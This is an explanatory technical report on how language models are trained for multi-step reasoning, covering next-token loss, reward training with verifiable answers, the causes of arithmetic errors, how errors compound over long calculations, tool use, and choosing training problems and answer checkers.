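# Training language models for multi-step reasoning beyond next-token prediction

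## What next-token prediction trains and what reward training changes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of existing text, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the piece that actually comes next. Later they train it for particular uses, which since about 2024 have included multi-step reasoning, such as long calculations, proofs, computer programs and other problems where a single wrong step can spoil the result. For these problems, developers often change the training signal. Instead of predicting existing text, the model writes its own solution to a question, and a program or a second model rewards it for a correct result or for correct intermediate steps.

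Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to the "self-taught reasoner" (STaR) work of 2022, which used known answers to encourage written reasoning. The method's usual name comes from Tülu 3, a 2024 project in which Lambert took part. By Lambert's account, the first models to use the method successfully were OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in early 2025. Lambert suggests that success took so long because models first needed a certain level of ability. This makes sense, since a model that never reaches a right answer never receives a reward.

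### Tokens, probabilities and stages of training

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. A text can have a different number of tokens than words; the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows a German title with 12 words and 27 tokens.

The network computes a score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin with a four-word vocabulary, the text "So long and thanks for" produces scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network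 again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end.

A model's parameters, written together as θ, are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern model into four stages. Pretraining on web text and books produces a base model. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on instructions and good responses. Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses problems with a clear right answer.

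Pretraining already teaches some mathematics. A model that learns to continue "The square root of 4 is" with "2" has learned a fact about numbers the same way it learns who wrote a novel.

### The next-token loss

Write x for the question, y = (y_1, ..., y_T) for a written solution of T tokens, and π_θ for the model. The next-token loss for that solution is

L(θ) = − Σ_t log π_θ(y_t | x, y_before_t)

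where y_before_t means all the tokens of the solution before position t. In pretraining there is usually no separate question, only running text. Each term measures how improbable the model found the token that really came next: a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6. Training lowers the total, or equivalently the average per token. What the loss rewards, then, is giving high probability to the text supplied, token by token.

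One way to solve 47 × 36 is to compute 47 × 30 + 47 × 6 = 1410 + 282 = 1692. The table shows these steps next to a version with a carrying error.

| Step | Correct solution | Solution with a carry slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 × 36 = 47 × 30 + 47 × 6 | 47 × 36 = 47 × 30 + 47 × 6 |
| 2 | 47 × 30 = 1410 | 47 × 30 = 1410 |
| 3 | 47 × 6 = 282 | 47 × 6 = 272 |
| 4 | 1410 + 282 = 1692 | 1410 + 272 = 1682 |

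In step 3, 6 × 7 = 42 leaves a 4 to carry, and 6 × 4 + 4 = 28 gives 282. Carrying 3 by mistake gives 272. The addition in step 4 is correct in both columns.

If every number and every sign is one token, each solution has 26 tokens, and the decisive number, 282 at the end of step 3, is only one of them. Suppose a model being trained on the correct solution gives 282 a probability of 0.3 and gives much of the rest to 272 and other near misses (the next section explains why wrong digits keep probability). Raising 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the loss by log 2, about 0.69. If the solution opened with the word "First", also at 0.3, raising that to 0.6 would lower the loss by the same amount, although the solution would be just as good with another opening or none. The blog essay *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* notes more generally that this loss does not inherently distinguish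 tokens critical to the task from incidental features of the data, and connects this with models' tendency to lose earlier abilities during later training.

The next-token prediction loss does not depend on whether the training text is true. If the text contains the error "47 × 6 = 272", training makes 272 more probable after "47 × 6 =", although the correct answer is 282.

During this kind of training, the tokens before position t always come from the supplied text, even where the model would have written something else. Jurafsky and Martin describe this practice, which is usually called teacher forcing. A model trained on the left-hand column always has 282 in its context when it reaches step 4. If it later works alone and writes 272, it has to continue from a text unlike those it trained on. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes how such errors can compound. After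 an early mistake that the source of the training text never makes, the model's context becomes less and less like the text it trained on, and the problem is worst in long solutions.

### Why written steps help

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers first got models to write one by including worked reasoning in the prompt's examples. Developers now train models to do this by default.

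Writing out the steps helps because a standard network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that must answer 47 × 36 immediately has to fit the entire multiplication into very few passes through the network. If it writes out the solution, it needs to do only one short computation at a time, and later passes can use the partial products 1410 and 282 from the text.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested this account on multiplication of longer numbers and on a puzzle about finding the path with the largest sum through a grid. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, either to answer directly or to write out the steps first. When trained to answer directly, the model struggled to multiply two three-digit numbers and failed completely on larger ones. When trained to write out the steps, it was nearly perfect.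 They then removed everything except numbers and symbols from the training solutions. Accuracy did not drop and in some cases improved, so most of the benefit came from the stored results rather than the explanation around them.

To test whether a model uses the partial results it writes down, Zhu and colleagues overwrote single values in the middle of a solution and let the model continue. When they changed a carry in 8493 × 7 from 2 to 4, the model answered 59471 instead of the correct 59451, as the altered carry implies. The slip in 47 × 36 spreads in the same way, from 272 to 1682. But when a multiplier was 1, the model often copied the other number and ignored the altered digit. Such shortcuts were the most common type of failed intervention.

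They also made the model do more computation between one stored value and the next. In the grid puzzle, they merged neighbouring results, so the model had to perform up to three operations at once. Accuracy barely changed on values of one or two digits but fell almost to zero on larger ones. This is good evidence that a chain of thought works by keeping each computation short. But it comes from one small model trained on two fixed procedures, and in ordinary reasoning it is much harder to tell which tokens hold the results that matter.

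### The expected-reward objective

Reward training starts from a function r(x, y) that gives a number to a complete solution. The aim is to maximise

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with y sampled from π_θ(· | x)

which is the average reward over solutions that the model itself writes, taken across the training questions. With a final-answer reward, r is usually 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is not. Lambert gives the example of adding the primes below 20: the model puts its answer in a marked box, and a simple pattern-matching program extracts it and compares it with 77. For code, the program can run tests instead, such as whether a function for Fibonacci numbers returns 55 for the tenth.

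For the single question 47 × 36, J is the probability that the model's solution ends in 1692. If 70 of every 100 samples end there, J is 0.7. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model that writes 50 × 36 − 3 × 36 = 1800 − 108 = 1692 earns the full reward, whereas the next-token loss on the left-hand column of the table would give it no credit for that solution. *Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that the objective reinforces any reasoning that yields a correct answer. This includes bad reasoning, such as 1400 + 292 = 1692, where two errors cancel and the solution still earns a reward of 1.

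Imitation training and reward training update the model in similar ways. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares their gradients, the directions in which training moves the parameters. Both updates change the log-probability of a whole solution. Imitation training raises it for a solution that someone supplied, while reward training uses a solution that the model sampled and multiplies the update by the reward, which follows from an identity derived in the section on imitation. With rewards of 1 and 0, the slipped solution therefore adds nothing to the update. Methods such as GRPO instead compare it with other samples for the same question and lower its probability.

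In RLVR, as Lambert describes it, developers sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model's parameters toward the correct answers, and repeat the process with the same questions. Developers usually go over the data once or twice in instruction tuning, but in RLVR they can go over a small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times because the model writes new solutions on each pass.

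After reward training, the model still produces text by computing a probability for each possible next token, drawing one and repeating. Jurafsky and Martin describe the use of language models in general as "all just predicting tokens". Successful reward training changes the probabilities, so that 282 becomes a more likely continuation of "47 × 6 =". The phrase "beyond next-token prediction" in this report's title therefore refers to the training signal.

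### Whole solutions and single steps

A final-answer reward gives all 26 tokens of the slipped solution a 0. Only three of them differ from the correct solution: 272, its copy in step 4, and 1682. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the reward shows that a model's answer of "21" is wrong, but not whether the model mistook the order of operations or made an arithmetic error. The reward carries the same small amount of information however long the solution is. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes the same problem in training on human preferences, where the score also arrives after the complete text. The technical name for this problem is credit assignment, which means finding out which token choices helped or hurt the outcome.

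Sampling many solutions to the same problem is a partial remedy. For 47 × 36, the tokens of steps 1 and 2 appear in both correct and incorrect solutions, while 272 appears almost only in incorrect ones. A method that compares samples will therefore lower the probability of 272 more consistently than that of the other tokens. This requires many samples, including some correct ones.

A step reward shows which step is wrong. For the solution with the slip, the marks would be 1, 1, 0, 1 if the grader judges each step on the numbers it starts from; other schemes stop marking at the first error. Training can then apply the marks to individual tokens. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) summarises one such method, CAPO, in which an existing language model looks for incorrect steps and training penalises only the tokens inside them. Here, those would be the five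 tokens of "47 × 6 = 272". A program can compare the final answers 1682 and 1692, but judging steps in ordinary written reasoning usually takes people or a trained model, and both make mistakes.

| | Next-token prediction | Final-answer reward | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | People or another model | The model in training | The model in training |
| What the score measures | Probability of each supplied token | Correctness of the result | Correctness of each step |
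| When the score arrives | At every token | Once, after the last token | After each step |
| Effect of the slip | If the text has 282, one costly token; if it has 272, the model learns the error | The complete solution gets 0 | Step 3 gets 0 |

The first two rows need not be paired as they are here. In on-policy distillation, which the Thinking Machines Lab post describes, the student model writes the text and a stronger teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. In one of the post's examples, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin the mistakes but not the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it. The same should be true of 1682 after "1410 + 272 =".

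More frequent scores are not always better. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) reports that, in training with a teacher, scoring as little as one token per solution can be enough to improve reasoning. It also cites earlier work in which training on only the minority of tokens where the model was most uncertain improved the model more than training on all of them. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) finds that when checked problems are scarce, a single reward for the complete solution is most useful for models that can explore and discover better behaviour, while token-by-token supervision from a teacher is better suited to compressing that behaviour.

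## Why models give probability to wrong calculations

A model that writes 272 after "47 × 6 =" may have given most of the probability to the correct answer, 282, but the random draw selected another token. It may also have given 272 the highest probability because training never produced a reliable way to multiply. Making the draw less random makes the first error less likely, but it doesn't help when the model's most probable answer is wrong.

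### Softmax never gives a token zero

Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, because an exponential is always positive. Suppose the right digit scores 5 higher than each of the other nine digits. Its probability is e^5 / (e^5 + 9) = 148.4 / 157.4, or about 94%, and each wrong digit gets about 0.6%. A model that draws all the digits of a 50-digit answer from such distributions gets the complete answer right about 5% of the time. With a gap of 10, the right digit's probability rises to 99.96%, and the complete answer is right about 98% of the time.

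Kalai and Vempala (2024) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that any model giving every string a positive probability must sometimes produce false text, though only rarely if the total probability of false text is small. An explanation therefore needs to cover the size of the gap between the probabilities of the correct and wrong digits, and why the wrong digit is sometimes more probable.

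A program can also skip the random draw and always take the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, ran five small models this way on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit times one digit up to three digits times four digits. The most accurate model got 60.8% right. In these models the wrong digit often had the top score, so softmax did not cause those errors.

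### What fitting a distribution of text explains

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a base model can produce errors even if its training text contains none. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. They then relate the task of writing valid text to the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid:

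err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text sampled from the model belongs to E.
- err_iiv is the error rate on an "Is-It-Valid" test. Half of the test items come from the training distribution, and the other half are a uniform random selection from E. The model acts as the judge: a text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
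- δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. It is the difference between the share of the model's own samples that lie above 1/|E| and the share of training texts that do.

The bound follows from the two kinds of mistake the test can make. Every error that the test wrongly accepts has a model probability above 1/|E|, so the accepted fraction of E is at most the total probability the model gives those errors. Every valid text that the test wrongly rejects has a model probability of at most 1/|E|. The training distribution gives the texts at or below this threshold at most δ more total probability than the model does. The model's probability there is split between errors and at most |V| valid texts, each with probability at most 1/|E|. Adding the two parts gives 2·err_iiv ≤ err + |V|/|E| + δ.

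Training on the next-token loss tends to make δ small. If we multiply the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor s, then divide the probabilities of all texts by their new total so that they add up to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 has size δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training has not finished.

The bound applies, for example, to questions about a birthday that is missing from the training text. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio term is 2/364, or about 0.005. A well-calibrated model that misjudges 20% of the test items must state a wrong date at least 39% of the time. The argument applies to any model that fits a distribution of text, whether or not it predicts one token at a time.

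Arithmetic is different, because a rule separates right sums from wrong ones. A model that has learned the rule can score zero on err_iiv, and the bound then allows it to make no errors at all. Kalai and Vempala draw the same distinction between arbitrary facts and systematic ones such as 572 < 120523, and find no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on the systematic ones. Wrong sums therefore point to a poorly learned procedure. Kalai and colleagues call this a "poor model" error and give two possible sources: the type of network cannot represent the rule, or it can but training has settled on a bad fit. (They also argue that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing after pretraining, which the section on checking answers takes up.)

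For addition, the evidence points to a bad fit, because the same type of network can hold a much better procedure than ordinary training produced. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on sums of numbers with up to 30 digits. Its accuracy fell as the numbers grew, even after further training on practice sums. In ten separate sessions, an AI agent then wrote new weights directly into this model or a smaller relative. All ten modified models solved every test problem exactly, with 100 problems at each length, although the agent could only try them on numbers of up to 12 digits. A run of five to eight columns that each sum to 9 could still make them fail.

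### Heuristics in place of a procedure

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how pretrained models, mostly from the Llama family, do arithmetic. They found what they call a "bag of heuristics". Many neurons each respond to a rough feature, such as the range a number falls in or a pattern in its digits, and raise the scores of results that fit. No part of the network was dedicated to passing carries from one column to the next. The right answer usually scores highest because it fits more of the heuristics than any other result does.

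This kind of mechanism would give a lot of probability to near misses. For 47 × 6, suppose one heuristic favours results between 250 and 300 and another favours results ending in 2. Both support 272 as well as the correct answer, 282, and only a further heuristic about the tens digit can separate the two. Nikankin and colleagues studied only short problems that a model answers in a single pass through the network, so their finding does not show how a large model works through a long written calculation.

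*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives some indirect evidence that models don't carry out the school method. It compares three checkpoints of a model at successive stages of post-training. Accuracy was 97.7–99.6% on two-digit numbers and lower on numbers with four and six digits. But problems built to contain long chains of carries were the easiest group, at 96.8–100%, while a group labelled "carry-distractor" was the hardest, at 65.6–73.8%. A model that carried out the school method would not be more accurate on long chains than on varied problems with short ones.

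The format of the training text can determine whether a network learns to carry. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a tiny transformer from scratch on a million multiplications of two four-digit numbers, with no written steps. The network got 1% of new problems right when they wrote the digits without spaces. With a space between digits, three runs got 89%, 80% and 78% right. Each space probably helps by giving the network a position where it can work out the next digit without also representing the previous one.

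They also found the carry inside the network. At the space before each answer digit, the internal state lay on a ring, and its angle corresponded to the incoming carry. When they replaced that state with one from a problem with a different carry, the digit changed to match in up to 84% of cases for one of the middle columns. The network learned the outer digits first and the middle digits, where long multiplication adds up the most products, last. The remaining errors were almost all off by one.

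### Correct prefixes can hide a failure to plan

Teacher forcing, which means always giving the model the correct earlier tokens during training, can prevent it from learning a procedure even with unlimited data. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed this with a simple puzzle. Several paths lead out from a centre, and one of them ends at a goal. The model receives the centre, the goal and a shuffled list of all the connections, and must write the path from the centre to the goal.

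Only the first step is difficult, and a model can find it by working backwards from the goal. During training, however, the correct first step is already in the text when the model predicts the second, so it only has to look up which point comes next in the list. It can predict every later step the same way, without considering the goal. Once it has learned this shortcut, it learns nothing more about planning from those steps, and the first step alone gives it too little information to discover the backwards method.

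Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 such puzzles until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new puzzles of the same size, accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of paths, the same as random guessing. To confirm the cause, they gave the networks a random first step, and the networks followed that path to its end almost 100% of the time. When the training answers ran backwards from the goal, even networks trained from scratch learned the task.

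Addition has a similar structure, because a model writes the leftmost digit first but carries start from the rightmost. The sum 4567 + 5432 is 9999, while 4567 + 5433 is 10000. Here, changing the last digit of one number by 1 changes every digit of the answer, including the first.

### Misaligned digits and wrong carries

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, measured how often large commercial models get addition wrong. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and asked each model for only the sum. They counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. The models, all from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without tools, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most made noticeable numbers of errors at 20 digits.

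Two kinds of error accounted for most of the failures. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum, which would happen by chance about 0.002% of the time.

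A close-carry error is a wrongly added or missed carry in a column whose total is near the point where a carry begins. In 10 + 19, the units add up to 9, and a model that carries anyway writes a 3 in the tens place instead of a 2. In 11 + 19, the units add up to 10, and a model that fails to carry writes a 2 there instead of a 3. Close-carry and misalignment errors together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude made mostly close-carry errors, while the other two models made mostly misalignment errors.

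In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the close carries. They describe the carry into a column as a continuous quantity that the network must round down. This quantity is the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the digit sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. For the leading digit of 4567 + 5432 it is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.999, which rounds down to 0. For 4567 + 5433 it is exactly 1. A tiny amount of noise inside the network is enough to make it confuse the two. Errors in the models they tested did cluster where the quantity was near a whole number, and were rare in between. The close carries that Bie and colleagues count are exactly the cases where it lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

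Misalignment is partly related to how a model splits numbers into tokens. GPT-5 reads a long number in groups of three digits from the left, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. Its accuracy was clearly higher when the length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which appear to group digits in the same way, most often misaligned digits by three places, while the Gemini models, which read digits one at a time, usually misaligned them by one. Yet the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. Longer tokens may therefore help with alignment, as long as the digits divide evenly into groups.

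Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when it could run code, and it usually wrote a short Python script for the sum. It still made some errors because it either did not run code or copied the result incorrectly.

### Newer models and multiplication

Models have improved much since those tests. *Sketchpad* (2026) tested a range of models on 220 problems, with sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly. Its three errors were all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The wrong answers were complete and in the same form as the correct ones, so a reader could not have spotted them without redoing the sum.

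Multiplication without visible working has improved even faster. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports 33.2% accuracy for GPT-5.2 on its multiplication task and 98.5% for GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 first wrote the numbers from 1 to 100, which carry no information about the problem, its accuracy reached 100%. This suggests that the model can use extra tokens for computation that does not appear in the text. Selection effects may have influenced the results for both models, because experimenters cannot fill in the start of either model's answer.

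Small models still make enough mistakes for researchers to study the pattern. Bolton and colleagues found that the rounding account of Wen and colleagues does not extend to multiplication. For Qwen3.5-2B, the best-fitting curve predicted errors worse than a flat line would. One reason may be that multiplication involves much larger carries. The quantity to be rounded reaches 17 in one column of 99 × 99, but always stays below 2 when adding two numbers.

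When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a multiplication wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The model seems to track a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands places, most wrong digits were off by one, as in addition. The tens-digit pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, which were also much less accurate, so it is probably not a general feature of multiplication errors.

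### How errors add up over many steps

If each step of a calculation is correct 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 50 steps of a 50-step calculation are correct about 61% of the time (0.99^50). For 200 steps, this falls to about 13%. To get all 50 steps right 99% of the time, a model must get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this arithmetic but point out that it assumes the model is nearly always right about the next step. Such a model has learned the procedure and only makes mistakes in carrying it out, so a program that detects mistakes and backtracks could correct them. In the path puzzle, the model guesses the very first step, so it has no good plan for such a program to recover.

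Researchers disagree about whether errors are independent. Bie and colleagues find that errors on close carries largely are. If these errors are independent and a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it should get a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. They selected problems with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and chose p for each model to match its error rate on them. They then counted how many close carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts often closely matched the prediction, most of all for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer errors than predicted on the last close carry.

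Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that the formula that assumes independent errors fits their data badly. They compare the real model with an imaginary one that does the task perfectly. The vector that determines the next token differs slightly between the two. As long as the difference stays below a threshold, the right token is still the closest match, so the output is correct. But the difference grows with the length of the task, because attention, which weighs earlier tokens, gives some weight to irrelevant ones. The network uses the same faulty parameters at every step, so the errors at different steps are correlated.

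With a normal distribution for the largest error, this leads to

a = γ(q/2, q/(2ρc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where a is the probability that the complete output is correct, c is the length of the task and ρ is a noise rate. The number q counts the directions in which an error can plausibly go, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. In plain terms, the formula gives the chance that the sum of q squared random errors stays under the threshold. For q = 2 it simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(ρc²)).

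The table compares the two formulas after setting them to agree at 100 steps, with ρ = 0.0001 and an independent error rate of 0.46% per step.

| Steps | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 79% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

Under the independent formula, accuracy starts to fall immediately. Under the threshold formula it stays near 100% for a while and then drops quickly.

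Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The tasks included reversing a list, multiplying by 7869, adding binary numbers and listing the moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The formula fit well in nearly all cases. The Tower of Hanoi prompt gave the complete method, so the models did not have to work out a strategy, but accuracy still collapsed on long versions. They take this as evidence against the view that such collapses show a failure of reasoning.

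The formula failed completely on ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model uses different methods for different lengths. When they made it follow a prescribed digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted again. The explanation for the formula has weaker support than the fit itself. They assume that the variance of the error grows with the square of the length, as it would if errors at different positions reinforced each other. The data fitted equally well on average when they assumed that the variance grows in proportion to the length, as it would if errors in attention were uncorrelated. They preferred the square because it gave values of q that were easier to interpret.

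The two sets of results could be reconciled if p rises with the length of the sum. Errors could then look independent among sums of similar length while overall accuracy still follows the curve that Raju and Netrapalli describe. Bie and colleagues looked at problems with the same number of close carries, so their test does not show whether p is the same for short and long sums. Fitting p on sums with five close carries and using it to predict accuracy on sums with thirty would test this. The independent formula also does not account for misalignments, since one slip can ruin an entire answer. Misalignments were the main error for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model whose additions Raju and Netrapalli could not fit.

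### Remedies at answer time

The dispute affects whether splitting a long calculation helps. Suppose a model splits a 100-step calculation into two separate ones of 50 steps. If errors are independent, splitting gains nothing, because each half has a 79% chance of being right and the chance that both are right is still 63%. Under the threshold formula, the chance that both are right is 96%, provided that each half starts without the other's steps in its context.

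Writing out steps helps partly for this reason. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that every written token also removes small errors, because the network has to choose one exact digit, which discards the noise behind it. They got a further gain by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each digit with its place, as a term in a polynomial, before multiplying. With this prompt, Flash outperformed the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ordinary prompt. The tiny transformer of Satariyan and colleagues reached at most 89% without written steps and 100% with them.

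Written steps still depend on getting each small calculation right, as *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. *Sketchpad* has a small model do long arithmetic one column at a time, so each step involves only a few digits and a carry. There are few enough such situations to check that the right token scores highest in every one. The right token's smallest lead was 3.02, for 5 + 6 with no incoming carry. With that lead over just one other token, softmax gives the right token about 95% probability, so random sampling would soon produce an error, but greedy decoding never does. The system answered all 220 problems correctly.

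Rechecking works best when the check differs from the original calculation. A model that repeats the same steps with greedy decoding will repeat the same mistake. A quick alternative is to compare remainders after division by 9, which are easy to find by adding digits. For example, 47 × 36 must be divisible by 9 because 36 is. The digits of 1692 add up to 18, which is divisible by 9, but those of 1682 add up to 17, so 1682 must be wrong. Checks that caught and corrected nine out of ten mistakes would raise the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance of getting 50 steps right from 61% to about 95%.

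A calculator or code interpreter does the arithmetic for the model, but the model has to use it well. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave two Qwen3 reasoning models access to Python on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems. The models rarely used it, and their accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 66% to 58% for the 30-billion-parameter model. On one problem, where the correct answer was 88, the larger model derived an impossible count of 75.625 objects. It then wrote a program based on the same wrong assumptions, and integer division hid the problem by rounding the result down to 75.

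Cheng and colleagues then trained the models to use the tool. They first had the models imitate a stronger model's solutions, which alternated between text and short pieces of code. For this stage, they chose problems that the stronger model solved more often with code than without. Next, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded the final answer but not calls to the tool. On BeyondAIME, the trained models reached 71.3% and 82.5% with Python. In the problems that the larger model solved, it used code more often to explore small cases or search through possibilities than to do exact arithmetic.

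In the imitation stage, training the smaller model only on solutions with code lowered its accuracy without the tool from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model kept writing programs even though it had no tool to run them, made up their output, and often ran out of space before reaching an answer. Adding ordinary written solutions to the training set raised accuracy without the tool to 49%.

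## Choosing problems and checking final answers

Reward training starts with a set of questions and a program that checks whether the model's answers are right. Both limit what the model can learn. Questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong have no effect on training, and a faulty checker can reward wrong solutions.

### Three ways to check an answer

The simplest checker accepts a final answer only if its text is identical to the stored answer. If the stored answer for 47 × 36 is "1692", this checker rejects "1,692" and "1692." with a full stop, so most checkers first remove spaces, punctuation and formatting.

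A checker for symbolic equality compares mathematical values instead. If the stored answer is (x + 1)² and the model writes x² + 2x + 1, an algebra program can subtract one from the other and simplify the difference to 0. Some checkers combine several methods. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested one that tries exact match first, then a numerical comparison that accepts numbers within 0.01% of the stored answer, then symbolic equality.

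Many different programs can solve the same coding problem, so for code the checker runs tests. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, one test might be that [3, 8, 5] gives 8. Often the reward is 1 only if every test passes, but according to Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed. (A later section covers programs that check formal proofs.)

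### Problems the model sometimes solves

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares a group of solutions to the same question. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training then makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

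If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that a group of eight answers is useless because all are right or all are wrong is p^8 + (1 − p)^8. This is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 92% when p is 0.01. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the variance of the reward approximates how much a model can learn from a question. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. *SPEED-RL* (2025) adds that when p is close to 0 or 1, random noise outweighs the useful part of the update.

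Developers therefore measure success rates and keep the problems with middling rates. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) describes a two-stage filter. A weak model first attempts every problem, and the developers drop those it solves easily. The model they want to train then attempts the rest, and they drop those it never solves or solves too often.

Measuring success rates takes a lot of computation. *CircuitLens* (2026) made four attempts at each of 16,478 problems, generating 65,912 solutions before any training. Four attempts also give only a rough estimate. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time produces four failures about 66% of the time, so a filter would often discard it as impossible.

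Filtering can also happen during training. *Online Difficulty Filtering* keeps sampling questions until it has a full batch that the model answers correctly only some of the time. This raised average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.2% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.5% for one with 7 billion. The filtered runs beat ordinary GRPO with less than half as many updates.

The exact range of difficulty seems to matter less than leaving out the extremes. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), training three models only on problems of medium difficulty beat training on the full set by 0.45 to 0.96 points, while training only on hard problems lowered the average by 1.07, 5.75 and 11.24 points. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) got better results on an arithmetic puzzle with a target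 success rate of 0.5 than with 0.3 or 0.7. *QUBRIC* (2026), which scored answers against written criteria, kept questions with success rates of 20–50%. Removing this filter lowered the score on one set of hard prompts by 6.8 points, while changing the range made less difference. The 10–30% range did worst overall, but it also left only 3,500 examples instead of about 8,000, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

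A problem's success rate depends on the model and its length limit. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) ran two models on the same 15,470 problems and sorted them into never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. Switching models moved 32.3% of the problems to a different group. Raising one model's limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%, so many apparent failures were solutions cut off by the limit. Developers also need to measure success rates again as training improves the model.

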